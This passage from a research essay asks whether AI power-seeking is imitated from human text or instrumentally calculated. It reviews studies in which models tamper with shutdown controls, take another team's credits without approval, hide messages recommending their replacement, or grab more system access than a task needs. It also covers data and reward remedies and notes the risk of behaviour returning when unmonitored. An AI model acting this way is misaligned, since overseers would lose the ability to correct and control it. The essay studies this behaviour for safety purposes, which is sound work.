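U is how much power would help with the agent's goal, R is the resemblance to scenes of human power-seeking, and b sets the starting level. For a pure planner, u is large and r is zero; for a pure copier, r is large and u is zero. U and R usually rise together, because people mostly seek power where it helps. A test in which sinister owners plan to delete a model just as it finds a secret password raises both, so it can't separate their effects. The tests in the table try to change one while holding the other fixed.

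| Change to the situation | If the agent copies | If the agent calculates | How planning learned from human text blurs the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power no longer helps | It carries on wherever people usually would | It stops | People also stop when power is plainly useless, and a good predictor copies that too |
| The agent can gain a kind of power no human has had | It mostly ignores the opportunity | It takes the power if it helps | The model can extend human habits, or borrow from science fiction |
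| The agent plays a different character with the same goal | It seeks more or less power, to suit the character | It seeks about as much as before | The character may plan differently or care about side effects |
| Extra power becomes very cheap | It stops at what people would call enough | It takes more, until the next bit isn't worth the price | Human text also describes people stocking up when prices fall |
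| Developers remove text about power-seeking, then reward results | The behaviour stays rare | The behaviour returns where it earns rewards | The model can rebuild the strategy from what it knows about money, tools and locks |

The top row is also harder to interpret because rewards can leave a model with a cached strategy of seeking power, which would persist after power stopped helping, just as a copied habit would. So an agent that stops seeking power at that point is probably sensitive to its usefulness, while an agent that continues could have learned the habit from human text or from rewards.

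### When power stops helping

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the most direct test of usefulness. It gave ten models seven office-like tasks in a simulated computer system, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud budget is about to run out, and the agent can ask for an extension or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent has to submit some analyses before the machine it is working on shuts down, and it can tamper with the shutdown controls. A program then checked the state of the system to see whether the agent had used the shortcut, so the main score didn't depend on the agent's stated reasons.

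Each model attempted each task three times in each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 attempts. Models took the shortcut in 86 attempts (5.1%). The paper gives the counts for the baseline and the blocked procedure. The other counts below are calculated from its total and the differences it reports.

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden but useful, official procedure open | 4 | 1.9% |
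| Baseline with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Baseline with a vague policy | 14 | 6.7% |
| Baseline with critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
| Critical stakes in existential terms | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

Making a permitted shortcut useless lowered the rate by 7.6 percentage points, from 17 cases to one. An agent that grabbed credits out of habit should have kept grabbing them. Higher stakes made no difference. This counts against the idea that these models were imitating characters in thrillers, who would break the rules in a desperate situation.

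The result is consistent with calculation, but also with copying sensible employees, who rarely bother with a shortcut that achieves nothing. The researchers made the shortcut useless only where it was allowed, so we don't know how much usefulness mattered in the four baseline cases where models broke a rule even though the official procedure was open.

Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 points. The models could then finish the task only by breaking a rule, so the increase measures their willingness to do that to get a job done, and is weaker evidence of power-seeking than it seems. When the procedure was blocked in the budget task, the model GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits out of another team's account and noted that finance would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

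Two Gemini models produced 66.3% of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none. Usefulness can't explain that gap, because the shortcuts were equally useful to every model. Human text probably can't explain it either, if the developers all trained their models on broadly similar text. Differences in post-training seem a more likely cause. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 84.9% of the cases, so there is little evidence of a tendency that appears whatever the goal. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that the behaviour doesn't confirm the instrumental convergence thesis, and they found no sign of coherent plans against the users' wishes.

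A much larger study suggests the opposite about usefulness. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated settings. They looked for unsanctioned behaviour, meaning acts that break norms or go against what people intended. For example, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive might hide one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. The researchers varied 12 features of each setting independently, with a few gaps. Six were strategic, such as whether the AI was threatened with replacement, whether its goal conflicted with the company's, and whether the forbidden act would work. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material and instructions about how to behave.

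They measured effects with a logistic regression, which works in odds, like the equation above. Going from 1% to 2% and going from 33% to 50% both roughly double the odds, so both count as equal effects. To compare the two groups of features, they calculated

strategic share = (A − B + C) / 2C

where A is how much the strategic features alone improve the statistical model's fit to the data, B is the same for the other six, and C is the improvement from all 12. If A were 60, B 50 and C 100, the share would be 55%. The actual share was slightly over half on average and between 30% and 70% for most models. It didn't clearly rise or fall in more capable models, although those were more sensitive to goal conflict.

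The features that mattered most were a stated goal, a conflict of goals, instructions to avoid acts people wouldn't approve of, and instructions about how independently to act. Whether the forbidden act would work had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that consequences influence the models less than the "narratively salient" parts of the scene do. In the equation, r looks larger than u.

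On the same scale, usefulness had a very large effect in *Instrumental Choices*. The odds of taking a permitted shortcut were 17 to 193 when it was useful and 1 to 209 when it wasn't, a ratio of about 18. Because a shortcut that wasn't useful was taken only once, the true ratio could easily be as low as 2 or 3, but even that isn't obviously small.

The studies may disagree because they signalled differently whether an action would be useful. In *Propensity Inference*, a conflict of goals could take up several paragraphs of workplace messages, while the sign that hiding information would be pointless might be a calendar entry showing that the sender and recipient would meet later that day. A model could miss the significance of that entry, and *Propensity Inference* acknowledges that what the models believed is unknown. The studies also involved different goals. A shortcut in *Instrumental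 Choices* helped with the user's own task, whereas hiding a message in *Propensity Inference* often served an aim the user didn't share. Models may well calculate carefully about how to finish a task but hardly at all about how to achieve their own aims.

### Unfamiliar powers and different characters

If an agent seized a kind of power with no human precedent and used it well, its behaviour would be hard to explain as copying. Marks and colleagues likewise say that behaviour very unlike that of any human or character would count against the persona selection model, except for mistakes caused by limited ability.

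Self-replication is a poor test because science fiction has covered it so thoroughly. A better test would use an invented power. For example, an agent in a simulated warehouse could find tokens that let it undo its last ten actions. A planner should collect them only when mistakes matter. But a model could still treat the tokens as a kind of insurance and copy what prudent people do with insurance. A stranger power would make this less plausible, but would also make it harder for the agent to work out what the power is for.

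An agent that ignores the tokens might therefore lack the ability to collect them rather than the inclination. *SchemeArena* (2026) offers a way to check. It places agents in realistic tasks and varies how strongly and specifically the instructions hint at a long-term goal such as self-preservation. An agent that collects the tokens only when told to has the ability but lacks the inclination.

Changing the character is easier. A researcher could give a model the same job of selling lemonade, with the same prices and rivals, and describe the model once as a cautious shopkeeper and once as a ruthless tycoon. If only the tycoon tries to buy up every lemon in town, the behaviour comes from the character. The descriptions must not change the goal, though. If the shopkeeper also cares about her neighbours, even a perfect planner in her place would have a reason to leave them some lemons.

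The effect of instructions in *Propensity Inference* has this weakness. "You Can Just Do Things", one of the lines that encouraged independence, suggests a certain kind of person, but it also tells the model what the user wants. It would be just as ambiguous if the model's behavior stayed the same across characters. If the Assistant is itself an ambitious character, it could stay ambitious whatever role it plays. That could explain why models in the role-playing study *ANIMASK* sometimes made the same choice with a character description as without one.

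### How much is enough?

People usually stop acquiring things at some point, and a planner stops when the next unit is worth less than what it must give up to get it. Both can stop at the same point under ordinary conditions, so the test is to change how much must be given up for each unit and see whether the stopping point moves.

Suppose an agent's project is worth 100 and has a 20% chance of failing, and each spare server halves the remaining chance of failure. The first spare saves 100 × 0.10 = 10, the next saves 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. If servers cost 2 each, a planner that calculates these savings buys three. If the price falls to 0.1, it buys seven. A copier that learned from engineers who paid 2 would still buy three. If it had also read about engineers hoarding cheap equipment, it might buy more, and then only the exact numbers it bought at many different prices would distinguish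 it from the planner.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) comes closest to measuring "enough" in practice. The researchers had models administer a Linux system, defined the least access each task required, and looked for anything beyond it. For example, an agent asked to create a user account that could read certain files would be seeking power if it also gave itself permanent full access without a password.

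The researchers tested seven models on 2,800 tasks in all. After correcting for errors by the AI judges, which tended to flag too much, they found power-seeking rates of 0 to about 5% per model. The judges caught every case when the researchers explicitly prompted for power-seeking, so the low rates don't seem to result from missed cases. The models were more prone to gaming their tests and resisting changes to their goals than to seeking power.

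The low rates suggest that these models mostly stop at what the task needs. Many human administrators are less strict and often keep access in case they want it later. But Azarm and colleagues had no human comparison group, so we can't say how much more restrained the models are than people. A planner would also stop there if it expected extra access to cause trouble or saw no use for it after the session.

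### What happens when the text changes

The tests so far try to infer what a model learned from its behaviour. Researchers can also control its training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and changed only the text about AI. They trained one version on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out discussion of AI and hostile descriptions of other intelligent non-human beings, which removed about 9% of the documents. They trained the last two on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

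The models then answered thousands of questions that each offered a good and a bad option. The bad option, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, would help with many different aims. The researchers had written the artificial documents around one set of questions, drawn from articles. They held back a second set, drawn from textbooks, to test whether the effects carried over to it.

| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
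|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Text clearly affected these choices. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Adding bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over to the textbook questions. A model that guessed would make the bad choice half the time, so the 45% and 51% may reflect indecision more than a preference for the bad choice. But guessing can't explain the drop to 6% on unfamiliar questions.

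Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training on example answers and preferences. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read good stories still chose badly less often (9% of the time) than the model that had read ordinary text (34%). Oddly, the model that had read extra bad stories also did better than the one that had read ordinary text. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to correct in post-training when a model has learned a clear concept of it.

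This is good evidence that text about agents of a model's own kind can influence its disposition, at least as measured by choices between two written options. It tests the common-origin claim only indirectly, because the text was about AI conduct, not human ambition. The filtered model was still trained on text about Napoleon, office politics and company takeovers. That text might explain some of its remaining bad choices, but so might poor understanding of the questions. The experiment also didn't include outcome-based reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether rewards would have brought the bad choices back.

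### Lessons from research on apes

Each of these tests is easy to get wrong. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", and many people took this as proof that she could combine words. Herbert Terrace hoped for the same from a chimpanzee called Nim, but when he later studied recordings of every session, he found that the trainers had prompted Nim without noticing and that Nim's longest "sentences" mostly repeated requests for an orange.

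They complain that AI research relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models in language that assumes they have beliefs and intentions. In one well-known anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker online and falsely told him it was blind. People seldom mention that a researcher had suggested the website and operated it for the model.

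The controls missing from existing studies matter most for telling copying from calculation. Many studies give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of maths problems and to allow itself to be shut down, and report that it sometimes ignores the shutdown instruction. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless cover story, such as which dessert to recommend. If the model ignores an instruction just as often in the dessert version, the shutdown result is not evidence that it treats survival differently. For power-seeking, a matching control would offer an agent a useless extra step that brings no power, to measure how often it takes unnecessary steps of any kind.

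Searching for a test that gives a striking result also distorts later comparisons with that result. Järviniemi and colleagues saw no unsanctioned behaviour in most of their early tests and had to revise them until some appeared. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions of a test, 50 times each, and the true rate is 2% for every version. There is about an 80% chance that the researcher will see a rate of 6% or more in at least one version by luck. If the researcher picks that version, removes the threat to the model and sees the rate fall back to 2%, the threat will seem to have caused the behaviour. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues revised their tests on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

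The warning about language applies to this whole inquiry, because "copied" and "calculated" are claims about what happens inside a model. A model's written reasoning can't show whether its power-seeking is copied or calculated, since a model that only copies can reproduce the words of a person who calculates. Summerfield and colleagues think models could learn harmful schemes from vague rewards, and could also copy and generalise the schemes for power that people describe.

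### Choosing a remedy

If a model copies power-seeking from text, developers can change what it reads. Adding good examples seems more worthwhile than filtering out bad ones. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, models that saw the good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training made bad choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, almost as good as the 13.2% for models that saw them throughout. The models scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on general tests of ability, and the method did not prevent emergent misalignment. Removing text about human ambition would be harder to justify than removing text about robot villains, since a model that had never read about tyrants might not recognise one.

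Developers can also shape the Assistant character. Marks and colleagues want training text to include AI characters with traits that are rare in fiction, such as being comfortable with being switched off. They also recommend inoculation prompting, which means rewording a training task so that an undesirable-looking act no longer implies a bad character. Similarly, a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act, not to bully. If a task really needs administrator rights, the instructions could say that the owner has approved them. Using the rights would then suggest that the assistant is obliging rather than power-hungry. These methods help only to the extent that the Assistant character drives the behaviour, and Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could create goals outside any character.

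The obvious remedy for a planner is to change its rewards. In the earlier example of the website-repairing agent, rewards raised its use of administrator rights from 1% to 97%. If the developers subtract 0.3 from the reward whenever the agent takes those rights, the rate instead falls to about 0.02% over the same 40 rounds. The penalty works whether the agent first got the idea from a novel or from trial and error, so the developers could not infer the cause from its success.

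Whether an agent's power-seeking was copied or calculated affects what happens when the penalty no longer applies. A planner that has learned what the penalty is for may take the rights again as soon as nobody is checking. An agent that copied the behavior and has since lost the habit doesn't have a planner's reason to resume, though a new situation may revive an old character trait. Developers who don't know which kind of agent they have could combine penalties with better examples, and test the agent where it has no reason to expect a penalty.

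Changing the agent's options may help whether its power-seeking is copied or calculated. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official procedure again, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts. Giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck cut this to 4 of 18, as did reminding them of the policy. A model might prefer to report the problem because it calculates that this is safer or because it copies what conscientious employees do.

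### The experiment that would separate them best

The last row of the table describes the strongest test. Researchers would pretrain one model on ordinary text and another on text without accounts of people seeking power, then give both the same outcome-based reinforcement learning. They would also have to remove stories about power-seeking machines, such as HAL 9000, from the second model's text, because it could learn power-seeking from those too. Comparing the second model with a third, whose text lacked only the machine stories, would show how much the accounts of people add.

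The formula used earlier for training with rewards gives a rough estimate of how far the filtered model would lag behind the model trained on ordinary text. Suppose the ordinary-text model starts by taking unneeded rights in 1% of attempts and the filtered model in 0.01%, and that the rights again raise the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7. The starting odds differ by a factor of about 100, and each round multiplies both models' odds by e^0.2. The filtered model therefore reaches any given rate ln(100)/0.2, or about 23, rounds later than the other model.

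| Rounds of training | Model with ordinary text | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 40 | 97% | 23% |
| 63 | Nearly 100% | 97% |

If the results looked like this, human accounts of power-seeking would have helped the model learn sooner a strategy that rewards could produce without them. If the filtered model never caught up, those accounts would have provided something that rewards couldn't replace, at least with that amount of practice. The researchers should measure the models at several points, because a single measurement at round 40 could make a delay look like a permanent difference.

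Researchers should also train another pair of models, one given ordinary text and the other filtered text, on tasks where extra power doesn't help. If only the model given ordinary text sought power there, it would be imitating behaviour that had no current use. If both models sought power only on tasks where it helped, its usefulness would explain most of the behaviour.

Filtering is the weak point, because accounts of people seeking power run through history, news, business and fiction. Removing them would take out far more than the 9% of documents that Tice and colleagues removed, including much of the text from which models learn about planning. It would also remove many accounts of restraint, since stories about people who resist tyrants usually describe the tyrants' pursuit of power too. A third comparison, with a model trained without the same amount of text on unrelated subjects,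 could show whether the filtered model had simply become less capable. The researchers could also check that the filtered model still planned well on tasks unrelated to power.

No filter would be perfect. A model could still learn from the remaining text what passwords, savings and locks are for, and might work out the rest using planning habits learned from people. If power-seeking returned in such a model, that would show that it didn't need examples of ambition, but not that it needed nothing from human text. Testing whether power-seeking can arise without human text requires agents that learn without any, like the ones that played hide-and-seek, but those agents can't do the office work in which people worry about language models seeking power.

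The experiment would also need a lot of computing time. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, and they didn't have the resources to repeat the runs to measure chance variation. Their models were also too weak to use tools over many steps, which an agent must do to gain much from a password. A smaller pilot could start with copies of one existing model, give them extra text about ambitious people, modest people or neither, and then train them all with the same rewards for results. The copies would still be influenced by what the original model had read, but the pilot could show whether the effects of different human examples survive the reward training.
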